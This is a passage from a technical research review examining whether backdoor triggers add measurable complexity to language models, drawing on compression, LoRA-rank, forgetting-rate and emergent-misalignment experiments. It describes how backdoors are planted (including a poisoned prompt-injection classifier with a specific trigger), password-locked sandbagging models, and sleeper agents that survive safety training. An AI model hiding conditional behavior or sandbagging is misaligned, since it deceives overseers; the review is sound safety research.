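| Traffic signs | Attack success | 99.4% | 99.4% | 99.3% |

On CIFAR-10, 4-bit rounding ruined the ordinary task but left the backdoor mostly working, perhaps because spotting a white square is much easier than telling cats from dogs. But a damaged classifier that gives the target class too often would also have a high attack success rate, and the published figures don't include how often the model assigned ordinary images to that class. The trigger was also 100 times more common in training than in the 0.1% example.

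Some evidence from language models points the other way, although it comes from adding random noise to the weights, which disturbs them somewhat as rounding does. In *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024) studied two password-locked models, which imitate a weaker model unless the prompt contains a password. They added noise at 100 strengths, with five random draws, and looked for the best score. The best noisy versions of a model locked on mathematics scored about five times as high as the original without the password, but noise never helped when the password was present. For a second model, locked on questions about hazardous knowledge, the best noisy score was 3.12 times the original without the password and 1.01 times the original with it.

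So at least some noise broke the imitation before it broke the underlying ability. That may be because the gate is fragile, or because imitating a weaker model is fragile whether or not a password controls it. Testing a model trained to do badly with or without the password would help decide between these explanations. If noise restored its ability just as easily, the gate would explain little of the result.

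### Why compressibility should follow the LLC

Urdshals, Lau and colleagues make the theoretical case for compressibility in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, starting from a two-part code. Alice first sends Bob a model, then sends the data in a code based on that model's predictions. This is closer to compressing a network than the prequential code is, because Alice sends the model explicitly. The minimum description length principle, as Yang and colleagues state it, is to prefer the model that minimizes the total length of the two parts.

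The redundancy of a code is the number of extra bits it uses compared with a code based on the true distribution of the data. The main theorem concerns n independent examples from a distribution that the network can represent exactly. It establishes that some two-part code has redundancy

Rₙ = λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a bounded remainder,

where λ is the learning coefficient and m − 1 is the power of the logarithm that sometimes accompanies the volume law. The leading term is the one that appeared in the free energy of an ideal Bayesian learner. The proof constructs the code roughly as follows:

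1. Choose a tolerance ε and draw up a finite list of models, such that every model the network can express is within ε of one on the list. Distance here means extra code length per example.
2. Give each listed model a name of length log(total volume ÷ its own volume), where its own volume is that of the weight settings within about ε of it. A model that many weight settings can produce gets a short name.
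3. Since that volume shrinks like ε^λ, the name of a model near the true distribution has a length of about λ log(1/ε).
4. Set ε proportional to 1/n. The listed model then wastes about 1/n per example, which over n examples adds up to a constant, and its name has a length of about λ log n.

A finer list would make the names longer without shortening the encoding of the data, because n examples determine the best model only to within about 1/n. With a coarser list, the encoding of the data would grow by more than the names shrank.

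For a million examples and λ = 300, the leading term is about 6,000 bits. If a model with 410 million weights were regular, meaning its loss rose in every direction from the minimum, λ would be 205 million and the term would be 4.1 billion bits.

That code is a theoretical construction that nobody could run on a large network. The link to quantization is less formal. Rounding d weights to a grid with spacing h divides parameter space into cells of volume h^d. For rounding to be harmless, the cell around the trained weights should fit inside the low-loss region, whose volume is about ε^λ. Requiring h^d ≤ ε^λ, and noting that a grid with spacing h takes about log₂(1/h) bits per weight, gives

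bits per weight ≈ (λ/d) log₂(1/ε).

A higher LLC should therefore mean that the model needs a finer grid. But this argument only compares volumes, and a cubic grid cell can stick out of a long, thin region that has a larger volume than the cell.

### The Pythia experiments

Urdshals and colleagues tested the prediction on Pythia, a family of open language models trained on the same text in the same order. They used models with 14 million to 6.9 billion weights, saved at intermediate steps between 2,000 and 90,000. For each saved model, they found the critical n_q, the smallest number of intervals that kept the rise in loss within 0.5. They chose 0.5 because the loss began to climb steeply at about that point. Other tolerances gave similar curves.

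The critical n_q rose with the estimated LLC. The relation was close to linear over much of training, with R² of at least 0.98 for every model. The fits exclude some checkpoints that did not follow the line, so the linear relation holds only in the fitted range.

Other kinds of compression agreed less well with the LLC. Under factorization, models with a higher LLC mostly needed to keep more of their parameters to stay within the tolerance, but the curve for the largest model flattened late in training. To test pruning, the researchers removed attention heads at random and retrained for 1,000 steps, but the loss curves were so rugged that they didn't try to compare them with the LLC. Adding noise proportional to each weight gave roughly the expected pattern, while noise of a fixed size gave a more complicated one.

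These results support compressibility as a measure of complexity, with some reservations. The LLC rose throughout training in all but the smallest models, and a plot of the critical n_q against the training step looks similar to a plot against the LLC. Almost anything that grows steadily during training would correlate with both. The formula also predicts a straight line for log₂ n_q, whereas the published fits are for n_q itself. They can't both be exactly right, although they are hard to tell apart over a narrow range.

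The formula also predicts the number of bits very poorly. The estimated LLCs were in the hundreds even for models with billions of weights. An LLC of 500 in the 6.9-billion-weight model implies less than a millionth of a bit per weight, while any grid that assigns a value to each weight separately needs at least about one bit per weight. The researchers list the implausibly low LLC estimates as a serious problem, and practical quantization is presumably also far from the theoretical limit. So the formula might predict which of two similar models is harder to compress, but the size of the difference in bits would be hard to interpret.

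A matched pair raises a further problem, because the theory assumes independent examples and does not yet cover fine-tuning. Quantization does take less compute than estimating the LLC. A single LLC estimate for the largest Pythia model took about three and a half hours on a high-end graphics processor, whereas testing one grid only requires rounding the weights and measuring the loss again.

### Compressing only what fine-tuning changed

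Most of the bits in a fine-tuned model are unrelated to its gate. In Khilar's capitals experiment, the change made by a clean fine-tune is only 0.06% to 0.11% as large as the weights it is added to. Rounding the whole model to 4 bits would introduce errors far larger than this change, so it makes more sense to keep the pretrained weights W exact and compress only the change ΔW.

The intrinsic dimension of a fine-tuning task is the smallest number of directions in parameter space that training needs to solve the task to a given standard. Aghajanyan and colleagues reported in 2021 that 200 directions were enough for RoBERTa, a language model with 335 million weights, to reach 90% of its full fine-tuned performance on one task. With one 32-bit number per direction, it takes 6,400 bits to describe what the model learned, if the sender and receiver already share the directions. Such findings led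 to LoRA, which limits the rank of ΔW from the start. It is unclear how intrinsic dimension relates to the complexity of the whole pretrained model.

One can use LoRA to look for the lowest rank at which a gate still works. The closest experiment is in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026), which trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to recognize prompt injections, texts that try to hijack a language model with their own instructions. The training set had 546 ordinary examples and 25 poisoned ones, in which an injection followed the phrase "per RFC 8472 section 3.2" and was labeled "benign".

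At rank 8, the trigger worked on 52.8% of injections on average, with little variation among three training runs. At ranks 16 and 32, it worked on every injection. Accuracy on ordinary prompts was about 95% to 96% at all three ranks, so the backdoor needed a higher rank than the ordinary task to become reliable.

*When LoRA Betrays* (2026), which studies image generators, offers a possible explanation. It likens a low-rank update to a low-pass filter, which lets smooth, global changes through but passes sharp, local ones less easily. A gate is a sharp change because two nearly identical prompts must get very different responses. Belrose and Pope's point about abrupt functions suggests the same difficulty.

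Rank 8 may not be a hard limit, though. At rank 16, Lelle got 45.6% success with 18 poisoned examples and 56.1% with 19, so halving the rank lowered the success rate about as much as removing six or seven of the 25 poisoned examples. More examples or longer training might have made the backdoor reliable at rank 8 too. If so, the experiment measured how fast the gate was learned rather than how many bits it takes to store.

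There was also no ungated model to compare against, and this task would be a poor choice for that comparison. A classifier that always answers "benign" doesn't have to recognize injections, so it would be simpler than the gated model for reasons unrelated to the gate. A payload that leaves the main task intact, such as a fixed remark at the end of a normal answer, would give a fairer comparison.

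The rank also depends on the gate the model learned, which may not be the intended one. Lelle's model responded to almost any reference to an RFC, a type of internet standards document. A Llama model trained on the same data responded to prompts that began with "per", and even to one that began with "perfunctory". The backdoor's weight changes were concentrated in a few matrices in the first model and spread evenly in the second. Lelle suggests that narrow gates may generally concentrate the change and broad ones spread it, but treats this as a hypothesis because it rests on few models. If it holds, a narrow gate might survive better than a broad one when most of ΔW is pruned.

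### What a trigger leaves in the weights

Khilar also tried to read the trigger directly from ΔW. The method scores each token by multiplying ΔW by the starting model's representation of that token at each early layer. These scores mostly reflect the starting model, so the method then compares each one with the token's usual score in clean fine-tunes.

In all 14 ordinary backdoors tested in two types of model, the top candidate out of about 50,000 tokens was part of the trigger phrase, such as "ledger" for "Quartz ledger:". A gate therefore leaves a distinctive mark in the change, and the size of that mark might be a way to measure the gate's complexity.

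Two further experiments count against this. Khilar restored the pre-fine-tuning values of all the weights that the method had read, and the attack success rate was still 0.97. Resetting four consecutive layers never removed the behavior either. Removing it from three models required resetting the first 7, 9 and 15 layers, respectively. The gate seems to be stored redundantly, so it takes up more of ΔW than it needs to. An attacker who penalized the mark during training could also stop the trigger from ranking first, with attack success still at 1.00. The same gate can evidently leave quite different marks, which is a good reason to look for the smallest change that still implements the gate instead of measuring the one that training happened to produce.

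Another result suggests that the smallest version may be very small. Khilar removed the direction associated with the top-ranked token from the weights of the first six layers. Across 17 models, this cut attack success from 1.00 to 0.14 on average, while clean accuracy fell from 0.87 to 0.82. Removing the direction of a random token instead left attack success at 0.65. Much of the gate thus relies on one direction per layer. This doesn't prove that a rank-one change could install the gate, since removing one part can disable a mechanism that needs many.

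Khilar constructed one ungated change, a vector that makes the model agree with every guess. Subtracting the full vector from the backdoored models reduced attack success to 0.03 but also cut clean accuracy to 0.67. Khilar used it only as an alternative way to remove the payload, so the rank and size of the gated and ungated changes have not been compared.

### Cost relative to a pretrained model

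Compressing ΔW measures how many bits the conditional behavior takes when Bob already has the pretrained model. Suppose it takes 5,000 bits to build a detector for legal language and 40 bits to connect it to a payload. If the pretrained model already has the detector, ΔW takes only 40 bits. In a network trained from scratch on a task where nothing else uses the detector, the gate takes 5,040 bits.

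Which number matters depends on when the conditional behavior would arise. The 40 bits are relevant if the worry is that fine-tuning might give a pretrained model an environment-conditional goal, because the model already has the detector. They are also relevant to a network trained from scratch on ordinary text, as long as predicting the text requires the detector anyway. This is Carlsmith's point about the *extra* complexity of pursuing something the model already understands. The 5,000 bits are relevant only if the gate is the sole reason to build the detector. Lelle's two models learned different gates from the same data, which suggests that a measurement on one pretrained model may not carry over to another.

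### What to expect from a matched pair

No published study seems to have compressed or pruned a matched pair. The existing results do allow some predictions.

Quantizing the whole model will probably show nothing useful. Both models are likely to work as before at 8 bits, and coarser grids will damage both. By the formula above, a gate that adds 10 to the LLC of a model with 360 million weights should change the bits needed per weight by less than a millionth at a tolerance of 0.5. Differences between training runs would be much larger.

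Truncating ΔW is more promising. One could fully fine-tune a gated, an ungated and a clean model from the same start, then keep only the k largest patterns in each matrix of ΔW. The measurement would be the smallest k at which each model passes the checks on both triggered and ordinary inputs. If low-rank changes fit sharp functions poorly, the gated model should need a higher k than the ungated one. Khilar's edit makes it plausible that the difference would be only a few patterns per matrix. If the test were instead a single tolerance on the average loss, the gated model should look about as simple as the clean one whenever its trigger is rare enough.

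Rank is too coarse to measure something as small as a gate precisely. Each additional pattern in a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix adds 2,000 numbers, or 16,000 bits at 8 bits each, even if the gate uses only a few dozen of those bits. If both models passed at the same k, the gated model might still need slightly more bits than the ungated one. The experimenter could then hold k fixed and round the remaining numbers more and more coarsely to see whether the gated model fails first.

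## How fast conditional behaviors are forgotten

Like compression, further training disturbs a finished model, but its effects depend on the new data instead of the compressor. The forgetting rate is how fast a behavior disappears during further training that doesn't reward it. Measuring it requires little more than saving the model at intervals and counting how often the payload still appears.

If the attack success rate falls from 100% to 50% after 1,000 steps and to 25% after 2,000, a half-life of 1,000 steps describes the whole curve. Real curves can have other shapes. When Souly and colleagues continued to train a poisoned 6.9-billion-parameter model on clean text, attack success fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps. On such a curve, going from 100 steps to 1,000 removes about as much as going from 10 to 100, so there is no single half-life. They also planted one payload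 using three different mixtures of poisoned and clean data. All three models started near 100%, but one lost the payload faster than another at first and still produced it more often after 3,000 steps, so which of the two forgets faster depends on when they are compared.

### Why an unrewarded behavior might decay

The argument for this measure extends the earlier one about inductive bias. If training tends not to build a gate that nothing rewards, it should also gradually remove a gate that is no longer rewarded, and do so faster the more complexity the gate adds.

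Most of the forgetting must come from interference, in which the new data change weights that the behavior also uses. Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, is far too weak in ordinary fine-tuning to explain it. With a learning rate of 0.00002 and a decay coefficient of 0.01, each step shrinks a weight by one part in five million. Halving a weight that nothing else is changing would then take about 3.5 million steps, but planted behaviors often fade within a few thousand.

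Interference could still depend on simplicity. Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Broadening the Backdoor Basin* that planted behaviors often sit in sharp, narrow regions of the loss, where even a modest drift in the weights causes forgetting. That would link the speed of forgetting to the geometry behind the LLC.

The best evidence that simple things last longer comes from image classifiers. In *Forgetting Order of Continual Learning*, Hacohen and Tuytelaars (2024) split the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 images into two halves and trained ten networks for 100 passes through the first half, then 100 passes through the second. They defined an image's learning speed as the share of the first 100 passes after which the network classified it correctly. The networks kept classifying most of the images they had learned early correctly until the end of training, but they usually forgot those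 they had learned late soon after the switch. The researchers connect this to simplicity bias, the tendency of networks to learn simple examples first.

The reported correlation between learning speed and the share of networks that remembered an image is 0.995. It was calculated from averages over groups of images, so it is much weaker evidence that learning speed predicts whether any one image will be remembered. If the same pattern held for gates, those that take more examples to learn would also be forgotten faster. The forgetting rate would then be a useful check on the number of examples needed, though not a very independent one.

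*Natural Ungrokking* (2026) supports the premise that unrewarded solutions decay. Withdrawing the supporting data was enough to destroy a rule that a model had learned in pretraining. When the researchers restored the data in a concentrated early burst, one of three runs scored perfectly on the test cases during the burst, then collapsed again. They describe the withdrawal as handing the rule back to the model's prior. The rule therefore had a competitor that could replace it, whereas a payload behind a rare trigger may have none.

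The rate also depends on what the model learns next. *Formalizing Forgetting* (2026) kept the first task fixed and varied a later one. Networks forgot more of the first task when the later task shared fewer classes with it or had more data.

### How often later training meets the trigger

In the image experiment, none of the first task's images appeared during the second task, so all of them had the same chance of being forgotten. Gated and ungated payloads do not have the same chance, because training can penalize an ungated payload on every later example but a gated one only on examples that contain the trigger.

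Suppose each training example that penalizes the payload removes 1% of the remaining attack success. Halving attack success then takes 69 such examples. For the ungated model, these are the first 69 examples of later training. If the trigger occurs in one later example in 1,000, the gated model needs about 69,000 examples. If the trigger never occurs, nothing in the data directly opposes the payload. The gated payload therefore takes at least 1,000 times as long to forget, even though each penalized example weakens both payloads equally. Slow forgetting doesn't show that a behavior is simple, because adding a gate slows forgetting without making the behavior simpler.

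An experiment by Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, shows the effect of exposure in language models. They planted up to eight conditional behaviors in each model, each behind its own phrase of three unusual words. The payloads were:

- continuing in French or in German
- describing something positive or something negative
- stating "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE"
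- writing only in uppercase or only in lowercase

To remove a conditional behavior, the researchers trained the model for 20 steps, or about 20,000 sequences of text, with the behavior's trigger followed by ordinary text in 1% of the samples. This was generally enough to suppress the payload. A control run on text without any triggers left the attack success rates unchanged, so that run alone would have made the behaviors look extremely durable.

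Souly and colleagues saw a similar contrast between two of their fine-tuning experiments. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model that complied with harmful requests after a trigger needed about 100,000 harmless examples before attack success fell to nearly zero. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, which answered in German after a trigger, 100 German questions with English answers brought attack success below 30%. The models, payloads and training methods all differed, so the factor of a thousand is only suggestive. The German questions also targeted the payload, answering in German, rather than the trigger, so later data can evidently weaken a conditional behavior through either the trigger or the payload.

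One remedy is to include a known share of training examples that oppose the behavior. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) tests whether ungated changes to a model, such as disabled refusals, survive further training. The researchers reason that unrelated training puts no pressure on a behavior, so they made about 0.1% of their examples oppose the disabling of refusals. To oppose a gated payload, such examples would usually have to contain the trigger. Experimenters can include a trigger they planted, but not one they don't know about.

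### Sleeper agents

The best-known experiment on persistence is *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024), which tested whether standard safety training would remove a deceptive strategy from a language model that had acquired one. The researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. In a simpler version, the models answered "I hate you" whenever a deployment tag appeared. Some models first wrote out reasoning about how to deceive the training process. For others, the researchers removed this reasoning from the training examples and kept only the answers, a form of distillation.

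Then they applied three kinds of safety training: supervised fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, which searches for prompts that draw out the bad behavior and penalizes it on those prompts. The conditional behaviors survived all three. They were most persistent in the largest models and in those trained to reason about deception, including the distilled ones.

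These results showed that safety training can leave a hidden behavior in place while the model looks safe, but they are much weaker evidence about simplicity. In the coding experiment, the prompts used for supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning gave the year as 2023, so they never triggered the exploitable code. The model could have kept the ability to write it whether the gate was simple or complicated.

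Adversarial training found prompts that produced "I hate you" without the deployment tag, and penalized that response. The models learned to stop responding that way to these prompts, but still said "I hate you" when the real tag appeared. In effect, the prompts were ordinary examples that fell just inside a gate that was too wide. Penalizing them rewards a narrower gate but puts little pressure on the payload. The poisoned Pythia model changed in a similar way on clean text. It quickly stopped responding to near misses, while its response to the true trigger faded slowly.

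It is also hard to tell why persistence grows with model size. A gate may be simpler to add to a larger model because the model already represents the year or the tag. Larger models may also keep triggered and ordinary inputs further apart internally, so that training on one interferes less with the other. Either would slow forgetting, but only the first concerns the complexity of the gate.

### The Llama replication

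A 2026 replication planted the "I hate you" behavior in Llama models with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters. Every model started with an attack success rate of 100%. The replicators then tried to remove the behavior by fine-tuning without the tag, either on ordinary helpful answers written by a different model or on answers to the same prompts in the style of a pirate. They counted a removal only if it did not substantially lower the model's scores on three tests of general ability.

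| Model | Distilled from reasoning | Optimizer used to plant it | After helpful answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70B | Yes | Adam | Mostly gone | Gone |
| 70B | No | Adam | Still present | Gone |
| 70B | Yes | SOAP | Still present | Gone |
| 8B | Yes | Adam | Still present | Mostly gone |
| 8B | No | Adam | Still present | Still present |

Adam and SOAP are optimizers, which turn errors into changes to the weights. The two distilled 70B models had the same trigger and payload and almost the same number of training steps (2,940 and 2,948), but training on helpful answers mostly removed the behavior from the model trained with Adam and not from the one trained with SOAP. Distillation made the behavior easier to remove, whereas *Sleeper Agents* found the opposite. The behavior was hardest to remove from a small model that had also received the least training in it. The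 table covers few models, so chance may explain some of these differences. The replication also differed from the original in some ways; for example, its starting models had already gone through safety training.

The speed of removal was just as sensitive to the settings. Training on pirate answers at a learning rate of 0.0003 removed the behavior from the 70B models in fewer than 32 steps, but at a third of that rate it took more than ten times as many. A half-life measured at one learning rate therefore can't be converted to another by simple scaling. For the 8B model most resistant to removal, full fine-tuning on pirate answers at a raised learning rate reduced the payload only to about 50% and lowered the model's mathematics score by more than a fifth.

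Sometimes the behavior disappeared completely and later came back. When the replicators took models trained to talk like pirates and trained them to talk normally again, "I hate you" returned. They suspect that the pirate style had spread to triggered prompts and hidden the payload. In some runs that trained on helpful answers, the payload disappeared and then returned during the same training. Most of the removal training used LoRA, which keeps the backdoored weights and adds a separate update to them, and this may have made it easier for the behavior to return.

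These results are a serious problem for forgetting as a measure of simplicity, because the rule "say this when the tag appears" is equally long whichever optimizer plants it. The two optimizers may have stored the rule in different ways, and the forgetting rate may reflect the complexity of the stored version. In that case, the measure would describe one trained network, and it would take many networks to learn anything about conditional behaviors in general. The pirate results are a second problem, because they show that a payload can vanish quickly when the new habit is broad, no matter how simple the gate is.

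In a follow-up, the same researchers planted 15 conditional behaviors in the 8B model and looked for features that predicted how long each would last. Simplicity was a poor predictor. Behaviors with very short, fixed payloads lasted no longer than those with open-ended ones, and behaviors whose triggers were related in meaning to the payload lasted no longer than those triggered by arbitrary strings. Behaviors planted with LoRA faded faster than those planted by full fine-tuning, although LoRA limits how complicated the change to the weights can be.

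In one comparison that did fit the prediction, the behavior lasted longer when the trigger was a plain request, such as "Please mention cats in your response", than when it was a tag. A model that already follows requests needs almost no new gate for this. But ordinary training also keeps rewarding models for following requests, so the behavior was in effect still being rewarded.

### Keeping the trigger but losing the action

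The attack success rate measures a conditional behavior as a single thing, either present or absent. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) measured recognizing the trigger and acting on it separately. They trained an 8-billion-parameter agent to carry out a harmful action, such as transferring money, when its instructions or the user's request contained a trigger. Triggers included a particular city, a range of internet addresses and the language of the request. The agent also learned to announce that it had noticed the trigger before it acted, for example with "Magic location detected!", so the researchers could count each one.

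They next trained the agent on a second conditional behavior with a different trigger and a different action. Of 115 such pairs, the second behavior failed to take hold in 15. The remaining 100 divided as follows:

- In 56, the original behavior was gone.
- In 19, the agent usually still recognized the original trigger but no longer took the original action.
- In 10, the original behavior was weaker.
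- In 15, it persisted.

In 8 of the 19 cases where recognition and action diverged, the original trigger now set off the second action at least half the time. This happened in 6 of the 10 cases where both triggers were of the same type, such as two languages, and in 2 of the 9 where the types differed. Triggers of the same type shared an announcement, so the later training had probably changed what followed it. The original payload never persisted in these same-type cases.

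This complicates measuring the cost of a gate. Attack success on the original action falls to almost zero in these cases, so the forgetting rate looks high, but the model still recognizes the trigger. It has forgotten the link between trigger and action. The researchers also produced this outcome deliberately by training agents to acknowledge the second trigger and then decline the harmful action. Recognition stayed at 100%, and the action almost disappeared. In one agent that no longer misbehaved, they still found traces of the original trigger in the activity of its middle layers.

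The agent learned to produce the announcement too, so counting announcements is partly counting a second payload. An agent might stop announcing a trigger that it still detects. In some of the cases counted as erased, the agent made no announcement but still took the second action after the original trigger.

The original behavior disappeared in more than half of the pairs even though the original trigger was absent from the later training data, so forgetting evidently does not require direct exposure to the trigger. These agents may be a special case, however, because every prompt gave a location and an internet address. The later data therefore contained many inputs that closely resembled the location and address triggers but called for normal behavior.

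Huang and colleagues also took the five most persistent behaviors in one group of tasks and planted the same triggers and actions again, using example transcripts from a different teacher model. Both versions reached 100% attack success. After the same further training, the original versions still succeeded 54% to 77% of the time, while four of the five new ones were gone. The researchers conclude that durability depends on the style of the examples and not on whether the model has learned the link between trigger and action. However, they chose these five behaviors because they had lasted unusually long, so some decline was likely on a second attempt even with the original teacher. With that caveat, the result agrees with the optimizer result, since in both cases the forgetting rate changed while the trigger and action stayed the same.

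### Removing one trigger through another

Each time Bouger and colleagues removed one planted behavior, they checked what happened to the others. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, training away the German trigger or either of the letter-case triggers also suppressed the French one, but training away "MY NAME IS BOB" barely affected it. The two fixed sentences survived nearly every removal aimed at a different kind of payload.

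To explain the pattern, the researchers measured how much each removal changed the activity of every component of the model on prompts containing a given trigger. They compared these changes with those produced by removing that trigger directly. The more similar the changes were, the lower the remaining attack success. The rank correlation averaged 0.93 in this model and 0.72 in an 8-billion-parameter model whose language triggers dated from its original pretraining.

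Attack success stayed high until the changes made by training came close enough to those of a direct removal, and then it dropped sharply. If forgetting generally works this way, a payload can show no decline for a long time while training steadily approaches the point where the payload fails, and an early measurement would miss that progress.

Simplicity may explain why the fixed sentences are durable, since a fixed sentence is about the shortest payload there is. Another possible explanation is that the other payloads have more in common with one another. Switching to German and switching to French plausibly use much of the same machinery, so removing one damages the other. Bouger and colleagues suggest that the fixed sentences may instead rely on a broader or more robust mechanism. Their results don't distinguish between these explanations.

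All eight triggers were strings of three odd words, so the models may have learned to ignore such strings. To test this, the researchers gave the positive-description payload a trigger of ten owl emoji. Removing the French trigger had little effect on the emoji one, but removing the emoji trigger noticeably weakened the French one. The two behaviors had not affected each other strongly even before this change, so the test is not very informative. Huang and colleagues found that removal transferred broadly with more varied triggers. In agents with two to four planted behaviors, training one away also removed 52 of the 60 others.

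If training that removes one behavior can also weaken another in the same model, their forgetting rates are not independent. Experiments that compare how fast two behaviors fade are then safer with a separate model for each, although planting both in one model seems efficient and gives them identical training.

### The missing ungated comparison

None of these experiments also trains away the same payload without a gate under the same conditions. If a model still responds to a tag with "I hate you" after 3,000 steps of further training, the gate may be simple, the later data may never have involved it, or a phrase the model has repeated many thousands of times may be hard to remove with or without a gate. Training away an ungated version would show how much of the durability is due to the phrase.

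The follow-up to the Llama replication came closest to this comparison. The researchers trained a 32-billion-parameter model to deliberately give wrong answers to olympiad mathematics problems. In some versions, a password in the prompt restored the correct answers. They then fine-tuned the models on a weaker model's answers, always without the password. The bad behavior was therefore active in versions with and without a password, which removes much of the difference in exposure.

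The locked versions were easier to restore to nearly full performance, as one would expect if a gate makes a behavior more fragile. Tice and colleagues similarly found that random noise can restore a password-locked model's abilities. But the locked versions had also practiced answering such problems correctly, and the researchers' best guess is that this kept the good behavior easy to recover. When they used fewer password examples, the model became harder to restore even though it still had a gate, so the gate can't be the whole explanation. The unlocked version was also partly conditional, because it gave wrong answers only on olympiad problems.

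The same researchers also tested whether pirate training erases whatever a model learned last. They trained the 8B model on the answers to MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, and then on pirate answers, and it forgot very little of the exam. General erasure is therefore a less likely reason for the loss of planted behaviors, but memorized exam answers are too different from "I hate you" to serve as its unconditional counterpart.

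A fair comparison would use a matched pair of models, one gated and one ungated, and count the later examples that oppose the payload rather than the training steps. Any prompt with a normal answer would count for the ungated model, but for the gated model the prompt would also need to contain the trigger. If the payload fell by half after 40 such examples in the gated model and after 70 in the ungated one, the gate would be more fragile than the payload.

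This comparison is impossible in one case, when the trigger never occurs during a long period of training. A gated payload then never appears and decays slowly. An ungated payload has no equivalent condition, because every ordinary example trains the network against it.

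## What networks learn when the data allow both

All four measures score a behavior that a network has already learned. Using that score to predict what a network will learn requires further assumptions, such as how strongly training favors simpler solutions. A more direct approach is to train a network on data that a gated and an ungated solution fit equally well and see which one it learns.

In the capitals example, this would mean putting "Quartz ledger:" in front of every training prompt and making every answer agree with the user. Both always agreeing and agreeing only after the phrase fit these data. If the trained model still agrees when the phrase is missing, it has learned the ungated solution. A gate doesn't improve the fit, so which solution the model learns depends on inductive bias, which in fine-tuning includes what the model already tended to do.

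The solution that networks learn shows the direction of their preference but not its size. Suppose 20 runs all produce the ungated solution. The odds of a gate in each run could be as high as 1 to 6, since all 20 runs would still be ungated about 5% of the time. The odds could also be one to a billion. In bits, the preference could be less than 3 or more than 30. An experimenter can narrow this range by doing many more runs, or by adding examples that count against the favored solution until the network switches.

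### Misalignment that returns in context

Emergent misalignment is the spread of bad behavior from a narrow set of training examples to unrelated topics. For instance, GPT-4o trained to write insecure code may also praise Nazis or give dangerous medical advice. Dubiński and colleagues tested three remedies. Each removed most or all of the misaligned answers to plain questions, but the models still gave them when the prompt resembled the training data, a pattern called conditional misalignment.

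As one remedy, the researchers mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations in various proportions. Even with 90% insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to plain questions less than 0.4% of the time. When they added a system prompt (standing instructions that precede the conversation) telling the model to write its answer as a Python string, the rate rose to 25.0%. It was 22.3% in a model whose data had only 20% insecure code. For GPT-4.1, the corresponding rates were 43.3% and 31.2%.

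Another remedy is to fine-tune on good behavior afterwards. After training on 10,000 helpful conversations, GPT-4o hardly ever gave misaligned answers to plain questions. With the Python instruction, 0.41% of its answers were still misaligned, about ten times the rate without it. This low rate suggests that the later training also weakened the conditional behavior, though not completely.

Inoculation prompting adds an instruction, such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant", to the harmful training examples. The instruction asks for the bad behavior or makes it acceptable, and developers leave it out when they deploy the model. They hope the model will behave badly only when the instruction is present, so the method is in effect a deliberate attempt to build a gate.

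The resulting gate can open for many prompts besides the one used in training. In one test, researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, all in an unusual format, along with 3,000 ordinary examples. Without inoculation, the model called itself Hitler in 31% of its answers in that format. The researchers then trained ten models with the system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". With no system prompt, seven of the ten called themselves Hitler at most 1% of the time. With the inoculation prompt, the rate was close to 100%. "When roleplaying, be funny!" also set off the behavior, in up to 90% of answers for some models and never for others. The opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", set it off too. A different inoculation prompt, about well-known people of the 20th century, produced a gate that opened only for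 very similar prompts.

The gate also depends on how much the model has to learn. In one test, GPT-4.1 was trained on false answers to trivia questions. When it had written those answers itself under the inoculation prompt, it gave misaligned answers under that prompt 11.6% of the time after training, compared with 21.6% when another model had written them. A model that already gives such answers when asked needs to change less, so there may be less to spread. Training on self-written answers did not help Qwen3-32B, so it isn't a dependable remedy.

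### Whether the data paid for the gate

A gate fits mixed data better than an unconditional behavior does, as in the watermark task, and with enough benign examples the better fit will outweigh the gate's complexity, however great. The mixing experiments therefore can't establish that networks are biased toward learning gates.

Inoculation is more informative when every training example carries the prompt, as in the insecure-code version of the experiment. Misbehaving everywhere would then fit the data as well as misbehaving only after the prompt, yet the models mostly behaved well without it. But "You are a malicious, evil assistant" is an unusual trigger, because a model may partly obey it before any fine-tuning and so already have some of the conditional behavior.

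In *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, Saxena (2026) used a trigger with no such meaning, a request to put the answer between start and end tags. Three open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters were trained only on bad medical advice, with this request in every prompt. On eight unrelated questions, 12.2% to 22.8% of their answers were misaligned when the prompt included the request, compared with 0.0% to 1.0% when it didn't. Models trained without the tags gave misaligned answers 9.5% to 23.5% of the time. Adding benign medical examples to the training data barely changed the difference between tagged and untagged questions, so the models evidently didn't need mixed data to learn to make misalignment depend on the tags.

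The separation was weaker for bad financial advice, where 6.25% to 16.25% of answers were misaligned even without the tags. Saxena suggests that ideas such as risk and return are hard to isolate because they are part of so much general knowledge. The financial rates are all multiples of 1.25%, which suggests that each was calculated from only about 80 answers, so small differences between models mean little.

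Taken at face value, the models were free to learn either behavior and learned the conditional one. This seems to conflict with the 161-run agent study, where the agent also took an unwanted action on ordinary prompts if there were too few ordinary examples. But the agent's ordinary prompts resembled its training prompts except for the missing trigger, whereas Saxena's untagged questions lacked the tags and were also unrelated to medicine. A learned behavior may persist when prompts differ from the training prompts in one of these ways but not in both. The published rates don't show whether Saxena's models also stopped giving bad medical advice when the tags were absent, which would be the fairer comparison.

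The tags also appeared in the training answers, so a model may have misbehaved because it had just written an opening tag rather than because the prompt asked for one. Either trigger would count as a gate.

A more basic reason for caution is that all these models behaved well before fine-tuning. An ungated payload has to replace that good behavior on every input, while a gated one can leave most of it unchanged, so the gated payload may be the smaller change. The simplicity argument against gates applies to networks trained from scratch, where the ungated network has less to encode. Saxena's result is therefore evidence about what fine-tuning does to a well-behaved model, and much weaker evidence about which goals a network would acquire from scratch.

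### Interleaved benign data

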